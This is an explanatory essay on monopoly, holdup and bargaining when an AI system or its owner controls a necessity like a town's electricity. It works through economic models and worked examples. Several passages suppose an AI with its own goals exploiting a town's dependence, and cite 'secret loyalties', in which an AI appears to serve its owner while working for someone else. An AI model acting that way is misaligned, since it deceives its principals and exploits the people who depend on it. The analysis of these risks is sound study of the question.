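# Monopoly Holdup and Refusal to Deal over Essential Resources Controlled by AI

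## What does it mean for an AI to control a necessity?

Some goods matter so much to their users that a supplier can bargain just by threatening to stop selling. Economists study this as monopoly and holdup, and competition lawyers as refusal to deal. Their standard examples are assets that people own and run, such as coal mines and telephone networks. An advanced AI system, or the firm or state behind it, could also become the only practical source of a region's electricity, computing power, medicine or food.

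An AI that controls a necessity need not do anything plainly wrong to exploit its buyers. It can avoid force and lies, deliver everything its contract requires, and propose new terms when the contract runs out. The buyers are free to reject those terms, but if doing so means a hospital loses power, they will agree to almost anything less bad than the power cut. The AI could therefore gain, through what looks like ordinary trade, much of what it could have taken by force.

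Wentworth's *Three Notions of “Power”* distinguishes dominance (others back down) from bargaining power (others give you things in trade). Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, received shows of submission from foreign envoys and sent them home with gifts often worth more than the ones they had brought. He had plenty of dominance but, in those dealings, little bargaining power. Kevin Systrom, who co-founded Instagram, was in the opposite position when Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012. He was rich and had plenty of bargaining power, but little dominance, since the company had only 13 employees. A monopolist over a necessity starts out like Systrom, though whether it stays in that position is open to dispute. One reader replied to Wentworth that the interesting part of dominance is the use of credible threats. On that view, a credible threat to cut off electricity is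 already close to dominance.

### The basic terms

A necessity is a good that its users cannot quickly replace and without which they would lose their lives, health or livelihood. The United Nations' labour agency, the ILO, uses a narrower test for strikes, allowing governments to forbid them in "essential services", meaning those whose interruption would endanger life, personal safety or health. The ILO list, as reproduced by the labour-law site WageIndicator, includes electricity, water, hospitals and air traffic control. A service that is not essential can become so if a strike lasts long enough. Other goods can also become necessities. A town can do without a grain warehouse for a day but perhaps not for a winter, and computing power becomes a necessity once hospitals and grids can no longer operate without it.

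A monopoly is a market with one seller and no substitute that buyers can turn to in time. In practice this is a matter of degree, because buyers nearly always have some alternative, even if it is only diesel generators on trucks. The seller's power depends on how bad that alternative is.

A supplier refuses to deal when it declines to sell, or when it offers to sell only on terms it knows the buyer cannot accept. Without the second condition, a supplier could avoid "refusing" by quoting an impossible price. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), any business, "even a monopolist", may generally choose its business partners. The exceptions under US competition law depend mainly on whether the refusal protects or extends a monopoly, not on how badly the buyer needs the good, though regulated industries may have separate duties to supply.

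A take-it-or-leave-it offer is a final offer that the other side can only accept or reject. A buyer who expects a better offer next week will wait for it, so a supplier who wants to bargain this way has to convince buyers that no second offer is coming.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to get its way against all others combined. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how other countries might react to an American lead in AI, describes it as the ability to secure preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. According to the paper, it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible. A supplier that controls something one town needs does not have this advantage, because the rest of the world can still send generators, lawyers or police. Whether control of a necessity could ever grow into decisive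 power is a separate and harder question.

### Three kinds of controller

The phrase "an AI controls the electricity" can describe three different arrangements, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

In the most familiar arrangement, a firm or a state owns the AI and uses it as a tool to control the resource, so anyone who needs the resource is bargaining with people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), a game-theoretic paper on bargaining between people and AI, treats the case this way. If the AI has no goals of its own, the second party is whoever controls it, and the question of how much the AI cares about everyone else becomes how much its controllers do.

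Some owners already have this sort of leverage. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* uses "AI coercion" to mean using or withholding AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation, though philosophers dispute whether withholding can be coercion. Its examples are Elon Musk's control of Starlink satellite coverage in Ukraine, American export controls on advanced chips, and China's roughly 90 percent share of refining capacity for rare earth minerals. These are good evidence that firms and states will use a chokepoint, which is an input that others can get only from one holder or from several acting together. They are weaker evidence about AI itself, because Starlink is a satellite network, and chips and rare earths are inputs to AI.

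AI could still change the owner's position by removing the need for staff. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that large undertakings today need large workforces (1.5 million people at Amazon), and that someone has to persuade those people that the work is at least acceptable. An owner who wanted to cut off a city's electricity today would need engineers willing to do it, but would not need them if AI ran the grid.

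An AI operator is a system that runs the resource for an owner and is supposed to follow the owner's instructions. As of December 2026, such systems exist in partial form. The fullest account is *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which built the software described. California's grid operator, which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 500 requests a day to take generators out of service and 200 more for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages. Each night, AI agents now go through more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes, flag anomalies and send the results to human reviewers, who make the final decisions.

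Elsewhere, the utilities NextEra and Santee Cooper have described savings from AI that include $20 million from better dispatch, the choice of which plants run when (Larson, 2026, *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*). Nuclear power is moving more slowly. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) describes the first US experiment in which engineers adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. Microsoft and the US Department of Energy have a $60 million partnership that aims, among other things, to automate reactor control with AI (Larson, 2026, *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*). None of these systems decides whether a town gets its electricity, and in June a national-laboratory engineer's slides for *Control Room of the Future* (Choi,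 2026) still described the human control-room operator as the "brain of the grid".

In the remaining arrangement, an AI pursues its own goals and bargains for itself. Nobody has reported an AI in this position over any necessity, so the case is hypothetical. Mohseni needs only two assumptions to treat an AI as a bargaining party, that it acts as if it pursues goals and that those goals can differ from the ones its developers intended. Researchers have observed both in existing systems. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) takes the extreme case and models a self-interested superintelligence as a monopolist over people who cannot leave. In this model, even that AI might not take everything, because it benefits from what people continue to produce.

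What can restrain a controller depends on what kind of controller it is. A court can fine a firm, and voters can sometimes remove a government. The owner of an AI operator can retrain it or switch to another. An AI with its own goals might not care about money, and what restrains it would depend largely on its independence, meaning the share of its output that it could still produce without human cooperation. It can also be unclear who is in control. 80,000 Hours describes "secret loyalties", in which an AI appears to serve its owner while working for some other person or group, so a town could be bargaining with someone not named in its contract.

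### Owning a resource and being able to run it

The owner of a power plant usually controls it, and the operator is usually just staff. The economist Oliver Hart's account of ownership explains why, and when this isn't the case. Contracts always leave things out, and *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) defines the owner of an asset as the person with the right to decide whatever the contract does not cover. In Hart's example, a power plant is built next to a coal mine. If the contract is vague about the purity of the coal, the mine's owner can decide what kind to dig and charge the plant's owner heavily for a better kind. The plant's owner can guard against this by buying the mine in advance, which gives them the right to order the mine's manager to dig the better coal and to replace a manager who won't.

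Buying or seizing an essential resource ends a holdup only if the new owner can run it without whoever ran it before. Hart notes that buying a mine would achieve little if its manager were indispensable, since the manager could demand a huge raise for making the change the buyer wanted. An AI could be indispensable in the same way. If a town bought its supplier's power station, or a government seized it, the new owner would have the turbines and the land. But if only one AI system could run them, whoever could withdraw that system could still cut off the electricity. For an AI operator, this would probably be the company that develops it, while for an AI with its own goals, it would be the AI itself.

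Canada has a mild version of the problem. Just Security points out that the country has committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies, which are subject to American law, still operate key facilities.

An owner can lose control more gradually than this, without any operator becoming irreplaceable. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model an owner becomes well enough informed to judge a decision with probability E, and the operator does so with probability e. An informed owner chooses for herself. An uninformed owner approves whatever an informed operator proposes, because overruling it blindly could lead to something worse. So the operator's preference prevails with probability (1 − E) × e, even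 though the owner could have said no every time. The owner's expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is what she gains from her own favourite option, α is the fraction of that gain she can expect from the operator's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of keeping informed.

For a given operator, the owner's benefit from being fully informed instead of uninformed is B × (1 − eα), before subtracting the cost of becoming informed. As the operator becomes more capable (e approaches 1) and its aims move closer to the owner's (α approaches 1), this benefit shrinks towards zero. An owner with an excellent AI operator therefore has little reason to keep paying people to understand the plant. Ceasing to pay them is sensible as long as the operator stays excellent and available, but it might leave the owner with nobody else who can run the plant.

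Aghion and Tirole were writing about managers and their subordinates, but two of the conditions they say shift real authority downwards, overload and urgency, describe a grid control room rather well. However, an owner who approves everything can still dismiss the operator if a replacement exists. Khuhro doesn't say how often California's reviewers overrule the software, which would be the most useful figure here. According to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York state auditors who looked at utilities' use of AI cited a risk in "growing dependency".

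### The town and its supplier

For example, a town with an old power plant might sign a contract with an AI-run supplier that offers the same electricity at a lower price, and then close the plant. If the supplier later stopped selling, the town would have to buy emergency supply elsewhere at a much higher price.

| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Value of the electricity to the town | $100 million |
| Supplier's cost of producing it | $40 million |
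| Cost of producing it at the town's old plant | $60 million |
| Contract price | $50 million |
| Cost of emergency supply once the old plant has closed | $90 million |

The $100 million value is the most the town would pay before it preferred to go without. This is a significant simplification, because a person on a ventilator has no such figure, or has one equal to everything they own. The example also treats the town as a single buyer and leaves open whether the supplier is a firm with an AI, an AI operator acting for someone, or an AI keeping the proceeds for itself.

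### Without a deal, and without ever having dealt

How would the town fare "without the supplier"? The question has two answers, and mixing them up causes a good many errors.

One answer is the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Before the town closes its plant, it can fall back on running the plant for $60 million. Afterwards, it has to rely on emergency supply for $90 million. The other answer is the no-interaction baseline, which is what each side would have had if the two had never dealt with each other. For the town, this is the old plant at $60 million, even after the plant closes. The two answers are therefore the same for the town on the day the contract is signed, but differ once the plant closes. For the supplier, they are the same throughout, provided it has built nothing specially for the town, because in both cases it sells no electricity there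 and spends nothing on producing it.

The disagreement point determines what the town will accept. The town once managed on its own, but that gives it no leverage now that it can no longer do so. The baseline is the right comparison for judging whether the relationship has been good for the town. Measured against the disagreement point, the supplier would seem a benefactor at any price below the cost of emergency supply, even though the town would not need emergency supply if it had never met the supplier. The familiar argument that a voluntary trade must leave both sides better off has the same flaw. The trade leaves them better off than they would be without it today, but that alternative may be worse than the position they started from. Mohseni's central argument against relying on mutual need between people and AI is that an agreement can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both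 parties and still leave the weaker one worse off than if they had never met.

The town created the gap itself by closing its plant, whereas the gap in Mohseni's model comes from what the AI can do. People's payoff if bargaining fails is (1 − δ) times what they had before AI, where δ is the fraction they would lose, either by fighting or because the AI competes with them for land, energy and materials. If the AI can get what it wants without taking anything that people have, δ is zero and the gap disappears. A town that closed its plant would still be exposed to such an AI as a supplier, because its loss comes from no longer having a plant to go back to.

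The baseline has difficulties too. The old plant would have aged, and after twenty years nobody can say with much confidence what the town would have been paying for power. The idea is even odder for an AI, because an AI that had never dealt with people would not exist. Mohseni avoids this problem by setting aside the AI's origin and asking what it could produce with all the resources and no human contribution. The baseline also doesn't settle what is fair. A deal can meet it by leaving the town slightly better off than it was with its old plant, but the town may still have grounds for complaint if the supplier keeps nearly all the savings.

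## How does dependence let a supplier change the terms?

Closing the old plant raises the most a supplier can charge the town from $60 million a year to $90 million. The electricity is the same, but the town has lost its alternative, so the supplier can ask for a higher price. Economists call this holdup, which means demanding better terms after the other side has made investments or given up alternatives in reliance on the deal.

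Unlike ordinary monopoly, holdup can happen in a market that anyone is free to enter. Even if dozens of suppliers competed for the town's contract, the risk of holdup depends on how many of them the town could turn to afterwards.

### The printing press

The standard account is Klein, Crawford and Alchian's *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a newspaper publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the other $4,000 just covers the cost of the machine, spread over its life. The press would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day if the owner moved it elsewhere. A second publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500 a day for the same service.

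Before installing the press, the owner would refuse anything below $5,500 a day. Once it is installed, the money spent on it is gone. If the publisher then says business is bad and offers a little over $3,500, the owner loses money on the investment but still does better by accepting than by dealing with anyone else, so the publisher can take nearly $2,000 a day from the owner.

The press's quasi-rent is what it earns above its running costs and its value elsewhere, or $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day. The appropriable quasi-rent is the part of an asset's return that a partner can take before the owner would do better to switch to another user. A second publisher would pay $3,500 a day for the press, so the appropriable quasi-rent is $5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000. The option of switching to that publisher protects the remaining $1,000. If the second publisher left, the owner could lose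 the full $3,000.

The press owner can exploit the publisher in the same way. Nobody buys yesterday's newspaper, so a publisher with no other press at hand would pay a lot to avoid missing a day. The owner could invent a breakdown, or threaten to remove the press in open breach of contract. Klein and colleagues point out that this threat is credible even though it is illegal, because the losses start at once. They suggest that this is why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't. A book can wait, and a press anywhere in the country can print it. Electricity is even more urgent than a newspaper, since a hospital can't wait a day for power.

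### From many bidders to one supplier

Auctioning the contract doesn't remove the problem. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) describes how competition among many bidders can turn into a relationship between very few parties once they have made investments they can't move to other partners. This change lasts through the contract and remains when it comes up for renewal. Williamson (1985) called it the Fundamental Transformation.

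Some of these investments are obvious on the day of signing, like a power station next to the town. Others build up during the contract. Williamson's example is the skill people acquire by doing a job. A supplier that has run a grid for ten years knows which transformers overheat in August. A rival for the renewal doesn't, so its bid has to allow for expensive surprises.

The town's exposure is its fallback cost minus the contract price:

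- with the old plant still open, $60 million − $50 million = $10 million a year
- with the old plant closed, $90 million − $50 million = $40 million a year

This is the town's version of an appropriable quasi-rent, and closing the plant quadrupled it. A relationship-specific investment is spending, or giving up an alternative, that is worthwhile only if dealings with one partner continue. Giving up the plant counts as one, even if the town spent nothing. If the supplier raises its price by $10 million, the savings that persuaded the town to sign disappear, and any further increase leaves the town worse off than if it had never dealt with the supplier.

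How much of the $40 million the supplier could get depends on how the two bargain, because the supplier would also lose its $10 million annual profit if they failed to agree. It would have more to lose if it had built a station that could serve only this town. The town could then push the price down towards the station's running costs by threatening not to buy.

### Gaps in the contract, and who owns what

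A contract that fixes the price at $50 million may not keep it there, because nobody can list everything that might happen to a power system over twenty years, and a court can't always establish what did happen. The supplier can still claim that a turbine needs three weeks of repairs, or that some new cost falls outside the agreement, and only someone who understands the turbine could show otherwise.

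A lawsuit over a clear breach can also take longer than the buyer can wait. In the 1970s the reactor maker Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium, arguing that delivery had become commercially impossible. Nearly three years later, Klein and colleagues reported, the courts had still not decided the lawsuits, and the buyers who had settled had accepted much less than their contracts promised. It is debatable whether this was holdup, though the distinction would have mattered little to a town that needed the uranium that winter. The economist Paul Joskow thought the parties had anticipated the risk and shared it.

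Hart's view that the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open is part of a theory he developed with Sanford Grossman and John Moore. Its best-known result is that people who expect a holdup protect themselves by investing less, so some of the damage occurs even if nobody makes a threat.

A short derivation shows why. Suppose the town can spend i million dollars on electric heating and machinery suited to the supplier's service. With the supplier's cooperation this equipment is worth v(i), and if talks break down it is worth only r(i). The parties can't write the terms in advance, because no court could judge whether the town had bought the right equipment. They bargain once the money is spent, and for simplicity they split the gain from cooperating equally. The town ends up with

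r(i) + ½[v(i) − r(i)] − i = ½v(i) + ½r(i) − i

The town therefore keeps spending until the last dollar returns exactly one dollar to it, where ½v′(i) + ½r′(i) = 1. The two parties together would gain most if it spent until v′(i) = 1. An extra dollar of equipment adds less when the supplier is absent, so r′(i) is smaller than v′(i), and the town spends too little.

Ownership matters because it changes r(i). If the town owns the power station, it can hire another operator if talks fail, so the town's equipment keeps some of its value. If the supplier owns the station, that equipment may be useless. The figures below assume v(i) = 8√i.

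| Arrangement | Value of the equipment if talks fail | Town invests ($ million) | Joint gain after that cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two act as one | Does not arise | 16 | 16 |
| Supplier owns the station | None | 4 | 12 |
| Town owns it and can hire another operator | Half | 9 | 15 |
| Town owns it, but only the supplier can run it | None | 4 | 12 |

Buying the station recovers $3 million of the $4 million lost to holdup, but it has no effect if only the current operator can run the station.

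Even when town ownership works, it gives the supplier less reason to find better ways of running the station, because the town could use its own threat to take part of the benefit. The theory therefore favours ownership by the side whose investment matters more. *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2024) reaches related advice by assuming that renegotiation is itself wasteful. In its model, a buyer should use the open market when suppliers' sunk costs are low. When sunk costs are high, the buyer should sign a supply agreement with an independent firm, provided the asset could also serve others. If the asset is useful only to this buyer, the buyer should own it and employ the supplier.

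### How often does it happen?

The most famous example is a dispute over car bodies, though it is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In 1919 General Motors (GM) agreed to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 percent. According to Klein and colleagues, demand for closed cars then grew far more than either company had expected. They say GM thought it was paying too much, Fisher refused to build its plants next to GM's, and GM bought Fisher in 1926 to end the dispute. Klein later added that the contract rewarded Fisher for inefficiency, since every dollar it spent on wages and freight earned it another 17.6 cents.

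Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, examined the records and concluded that there was no evidence of a holdup. GM had owned 60 percent of Fisher since 1919, although the Fisher brothers kept effective control for the first five years. Fisher had repeatedly built body plants close to GM's factories, and several of the brothers held senior positions at GM, which makes it hard to believe that they were cheating GM. Coase also offered A. O. Smith as a counterexample. It made car frames in Milwaukee, largely for GM and with much of its equipment specific to GM's cars, and the two companies worked together well for decades without merging.

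In reply, Klein agreed in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (2000) that Fisher had located its plants properly until 1924, with 12 of its 14 new assembly plants near GM's. He dated the breakdown to 1925, when GM's output rose 42 percent, before rising another 48 percent in 1926. Fisher refused to move production of Buick bodies from Detroit to Flint, 57 miles away, and GM had to pay the markup on the extra transport and labour. Klein later revised his account of the holdup again, in a passage quoted in Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007), accepting that no plants were in the wrong place and pointing instead to a 1922 change in the contract.

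A case that needs this many revisions is weak evidence. The Flint dispute did happen, but Fisher was also supplying Chrysler from Detroit, so it had an ordinary reason to stay. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, points out that GM could have outvoted the brothers after October 1924, when the trust that had tied up GM's shares expired. He thinks GM held back because it was afraid of losing them. GM's managers thought the factories would be of little use without the brothers' knowledge, and paid $136 million in GM stock for shares that the market valued at $92.3 million. Freeland argues that the real holdup came after the purchase, when the brothers were GM's employees and could still threaten to take their knowledge elsewhere.

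Coal offers better evidence because there are many contracts to compare. *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (Joskow, 1987) examined 277 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities, and found that the parties agreed to longer contracts when investments specific to their relationship mattered more. For instance, a power plant built at the mouth of a mine tended to have a longer contract than one that could buy from many mines.

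Later work mostly agrees. Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001) studied coal from the Powder River Basin and found longer contracts where utilities had built generating units suited to a specific coal. But mines with more capacity dedicated to a buyer had shorter contracts, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Companies may also choose investments to suit the contracts they expect, rather than contracts to suit their investments. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this problem by using the Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990, which changed how closely utilities were tied to their coal suppliers. The results still supported the theory.

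Buyers have reasons besides fear of holdup to sign long contracts. *Research shows risk aversion determines coal contracting behavior of US power plants* describes a study in which Jha found that plants also pay extra to avoid swings in the coal price. Together, the plants would have saved an average of $2.9 billion a year if they had bought all their coal on the spot market. Contracts have also become shorter, from an average of about 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 in the 1990s, according to *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*. Long contracts show that buyers and sellers take precautions, but not how often one of them would have carried out a holdup without those precautions.

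### What changes when the supplier is an AI

A town can lose the ability to run its power plant without anyone deciding to give it up. Aghion and Tirole's model explains how this could happen, since an owner with an excellent operator gains little by paying other people to understand the plant. The experienced engineers retire, nobody trains replacements, and ten years later the town may own a working plant that none of its employees can start.

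Lost skills make holdup more profitable because the buyer needs longer to replace its supplier. Suppose the town could do so in two years. If the supplier raised its price from $50 million to $90 million a year, it could collect at most an extra $80 million before losing the customer, which equals eight years of its ordinary profit. Ignoring interest, it would do better to leave the price alone if it expected to keep the town for more than ten years in all. If the town had to retrain a workforce first and needed ten years, the supplier could collect up to an extra $400 million, or forty years' profit. It would then do better to leave the price alone only if it expected to keep the town for more than fifty years.

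Fallback systems disappear in a similar way. A utility that trusts its software has little reason to maintain manual controls or a separate telephone line to its substations. Data can also make the town dependent on its supplier. If the supplier keeps the maintenance records and years of sensor readings, any rival has to bid with incomplete information and will offer the town worse terms to cover the risk. This is like reducing what the second publisher can afford to pay in the printing-press example.

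These are predictions from the theory, not measured effects, and handing work to an AI need not lead to them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation by itself doesn't disempower anyone, since people may still have the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their account, disempowerment becomes permanent only if none of these offers a realistic way to reverse it.

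An AI operator can also act as a single unit more easily than a human workforce can. Klein and colleagues imagine a peach orchard with a ripe crop worth $400,000. The farmer has already spent $300,000, and picking would normally cost $45,000. If the pickers form a union that can keep other workers out, they can demand $390,000, leaving $5,000 for transport and $5,000 for the farmer. A single picker who tried this would lose the job. Klein used the same reasoning to argue that buying a company usually removes the risk that its employees will use their knowledge to hold up the owner. As Freeland recounts the argument, hundreds of employees are unlikely to leave or slack off together.

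The need to organise a strike gives employers some protection from their workers. That protection could vanish if the workforce consists of copies of one AI system, because whoever controls the system could withdraw all of the copies at once. A union that forces better terms at harvest gains for only one harvest, because the farmer won't plant a crop that depends on it again. A town that depends on a supplier for electricity can't respond in the same way by going without it for a year.

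GM could not buy or copy what the Fisher brothers knew, but a town could, at least in principle, buy a copy of the software that runs its grid, along with the data and computers the software needs. If the AI is only a tool, the supplier would then lose most of its leverage. But if the AI has goals of its own, a copy would presumably share them, and the town would still depend on the kind of AI it was trying to escape.

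### Which remedies would still work?

A longer contract is the usual first remedy, but it mostly postpones the problem. *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (Cowen, 2009) gives the example of a private company with a 30-year contract to run a water system in Africa. As the contract nears its end, a company that doubts it will be renewed has reason to stop maintaining the pipes. If the government assures it of renewal, the company can also let the service deteriorate. In a town that depends on an AI supplier, the town's own engineers may no longer be able to tell whether the AI is maintaining the system.

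The town could also ask for a deposit. Klein and colleagues suggest that the farmer might require the pickers' union to post a bond, which it would forfeit if it raised its demands at harvest time. With a two-year replacement time, the town's supplier would have to post at least $80 million. A neutral party would need to hold the money, since a town that could seize it at will could hold up the supplier. A good reputation works like a bond, because a supplier that exploits one town may lose the others as customers. But both work only if the supplier has something it wants to keep. Klein and colleagues note that the threat of lost business fails if the relationship has a known final period, because nothing deters cheating in that period, and each earlier period then becomes the last one in which trust could matter. An AI that didn't value money, or that soon expected to have no use for customers,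 would have similarly little reason to keep to its terms.

Joint ownership has worked well in the right conditions. Oil producers and refiners often share ownership of a pipeline, roughly in proportion to the oil each sends through it, so that no outsider can exploit their dependence on it. Coase found in the 1930s that buyers commonly paid for the specialised equipment in a supplier's factory and kept ownership of it. The town could do the equivalent by owning the data and a usable copy of the AI. Owning shares in the power station alone would give the town very little protection if only the AI could operate it, for the reason given in the last row of the table.

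A second source helps even if the town rarely buys from it, just as the second publisher protected the press owner, but it has to be a real alternative. Two electricity companies that rent the same AI from the same developer are effectively one source. The town would also have to give the second company enough regular work to learn the grid, or it would fall behind the more experienced incumbent. Williamson notes that buyers can also reduce their dependence by choosing a less specialised design that performs somewhat worse. For a grid, this might mean using standard equipment that several operators, including human ones, know how to run.

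The remedy most likely to survive is keeping the old plant on standby with a crew that can run it. Unlike a contract or a bond, it doesn't depend on what the supplier wants. If standby costs $5 million a year, the town pays $55 million in total, which is still less than the $60 million it used to pay, and the most the supplier can charge stays near $60 million instead of $90 million. If standby cost more than $10 million a year, it would use up all the savings, and the town might as well have kept its plant running. Without a crew, the plant would sit idle and the supplier could still charge up to $90 million. The crew also needs practice, and running the plant for one month in twelve would add less than $1 million a year to the cost of electricity, on top of the cost of standby.

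Standby works when people can still operate the town's grid. If the system became too complicated for any human crew, the old plant might keep the hospital and water pumps going while everything else stopped. The town would also have to keep paying for the plant through years in which nothing went wrong. Closing it would save the town $5 million a year and raise the supplier's maximum price by $30 million, so the supplier could afford to offer a generous discount in return for the closure.

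## How are the gains divided when each side needs the other?

Once the old plant has closed, the town would pay up to $90 million a year for the supplier's electricity, and the supplier would sell for anything above its cost of $40 million. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. Economists call a market like this, with one seller and one buyer, a bilateral monopoly.

In 1881, Francis Edgeworth concluded that theory could give the range of possible prices but not the price itself. In a market with many traders, anyone who gets a bad offer can go to someone else, so the range shrinks towards a single competitive price. With one buyer and one seller, it stays wide. The town's range was $20 million wide before the plant closed, from $40 million to $60 million, and $50 million wide afterwards. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reports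 that for years most economists thought only a vague "bargaining ability" could determine where in the range the price would fall.

### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash found a way to pick one point. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumed two rational bargainers who are equally skilled and know each other's preferences, and set out four conditions for a sensible agreement. No other agreement should be better for both sides. Two bargainers in mirror-image positions should gain equally. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen anyway shouldn't change the agreement, and neither should changing the units in which each side measures its satisfaction. Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions: choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point.

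If p is the price, c the supplier's cost and F the cost of the town's fallback, the product is

(p − c) × (F − p)

and it is largest when p is halfway between c and F. The $100 million that the electricity is worth to the town doesn't appear, because here the town gets electricity whether or not it makes a deal.

Before the plant closes, the product of the two sides' gains is (p − 40) × (60 − p), which is largest at a price of $50 million. Each side then gains $10 million, and the product is 100. At $55 million, the gains would be $15 million and $5 million, and the product only 75. After the plant closes, the product is (p − 40) × (90 − p), which is largest at $65 million, where each side gains $25 million. The town now pays $15 million more a year, even though the supplier bargains no harder than before. Keeping the plant on standby would have brought the town's total cost to $55 million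 a year, $10 million less than it now pays.

The supplier may be dependent too. Suppose $30 million of its $40 million annual cost is loan repayments on a power station that can serve only this town. It owes that money with or without a deal, so if talks fail it loses $30 million a year. Its gain from agreeing is then (p − 40) + 30, or p − 10. The product (p − 10) × (90 − p) is largest when p is $50 million, the same price as before the plant closed, but a breakdown would now cost each side $40 million a year instead of $10 million.

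All this assumes that the two sides can trade offers. If the supplier can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the town should accept any price below the $90 million it would otherwise pay, so the supplier asks for just under $90 million.

| The town's situation | Least the supplier would accept ($ million) | Most the town would pay ($ million) | Price ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old plant open, equal bargaining power | 40 | 60 | 50 |
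| Old plant closed, equal bargaining power | 40 | 90 | 65 |
| Old plant closed, supplier makes a final offer | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Old plant closed, supplier loses $30 million without a deal, equal bargaining power | 10 | 90 | 50 |

Nash's rule splits the gains equally in dollars only if each extra dollar matters as much to a bargainer as the last one did. A town facing blackouts may care far more about securing some affordable deal than about improving it. If its satisfaction rises only with the square root of its savings, the rule gives a price of about $73 million, and the supplier gains from the town's fear without making a threat.

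Threats can also move the price directly. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extends the solution to bargainers who first choose what they will do to each other if talks fail. When both sides count their gains in money, the price shifts by half the difference between the damage to the target and the damage to the threatener. If the supplier can threaten something that would cost the town another $20 million and itself another $5 million, the price rises by $7.5 million, from $65 million to $72.5 million, even though nobody carries out the threat.

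### Patience and speed

Nash's rule leaves out the bargaining process, which Rubinstein (1982) modeled in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. One side proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer. This continues until they agree, and both sides lose something from delay.

Suppose a gain is worth δ times as much to a bargainer if it comes one round later, with δ below 1. Let x be the share that the supplier keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share that the town keeps when the town does. The supplier has to leave the town just enough to make refusing pointless, and the town has to do the same for the supplier:

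1 − x = δ(town) × y and 1 − y = δ(supplier) × x

Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − δ(town)) / (1 − δ(supplier) × δ(town))

If both have a δ of 0.9, the supplier gets about 53 percent because it goes first. This advantage disappears as the rounds get shorter, and equally patient bargainers split the gains equally, as in Nash's solution. If they differ in patience, the supplier's share approaches the town's rate of impatience divided by the sum of the two rates. A town three times as impatient as its supplier would keep only a quarter of the $50 million and pay $77.5 million.

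Rubinstein also analyzed bargaining in which each round costs each side a fixed sum. If the supplier makes the first offer and its cost per round is even slightly lower than the town's, the supplier gets all the gains.

An AI supplier might well be more patient than a government facing an election or a hospital with patients on ventilators. But if the AI is a tool, its owner may need a quick deal to pay lenders. An AI with its own goals might also be in a hurry if it expected its developer to replace it within a year.

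Reply speed affects the split separately from patience, although Rubinstein's model gives both sides the same time to reply. Suppose the two sides are equally patient, but the supplier needs one day to refuse an offer and make a counter-offer, while the town's council needs nine. With these delays in the two equations and a low daily cost of waiting, the supplier's share comes to about 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent, and the price would be $85 million. An AI that answered in seconds would get very nearly the full $90 million, almost as if it were the only one making offers. If the town authorised someone to reply within a day, it would restore the equal split against a supplier that also took a day, but would hardly improve its position against one that took seconds. For that, it would need a negotiator about as fast as the supplier's, which probably means an AI.

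### Fallbacks that don't help

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that economists had been careless in assuming that a better fallback means a better deal. An outside option is something a bargainer can take only by abandoning the talks. Their move-by-move analysis of bargaining predicts that it won't affect the deal unless it is good enough that the bargainer would actually leave. Otherwise the other side can ignore it. In their experiment, this prediction did well against the conventional method, which treats outside options as the disagreement points in Nash's formula.

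So the town needs to work out how it would get power while the talks continue. If it can run its old plant or buy emergency power by the week, that option is its disagreement point and the prices in the table hold.

Suppose instead that the town has no power during the talks, and that the emergency company will sell only on a long contract. The gain from agreeing is now the full value of the electricity minus the cost of producing it, $100 million − $40 million = $60 million. Equally patient bargainers would split this at a price of $70 million, leaving the town $30 million better off than with no electricity. The emergency contract at $90 million would leave it only $10 million better off, so threatening to sign it is an empty threat. Finding an emergency supplier at $75 million wouldn't help either. Only an offer below $70 million would bring the price down. (In Nash's formula, by contrast,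 a fall from $90 million to $75 million would have cut the price from $65 million to $57.5 million.)

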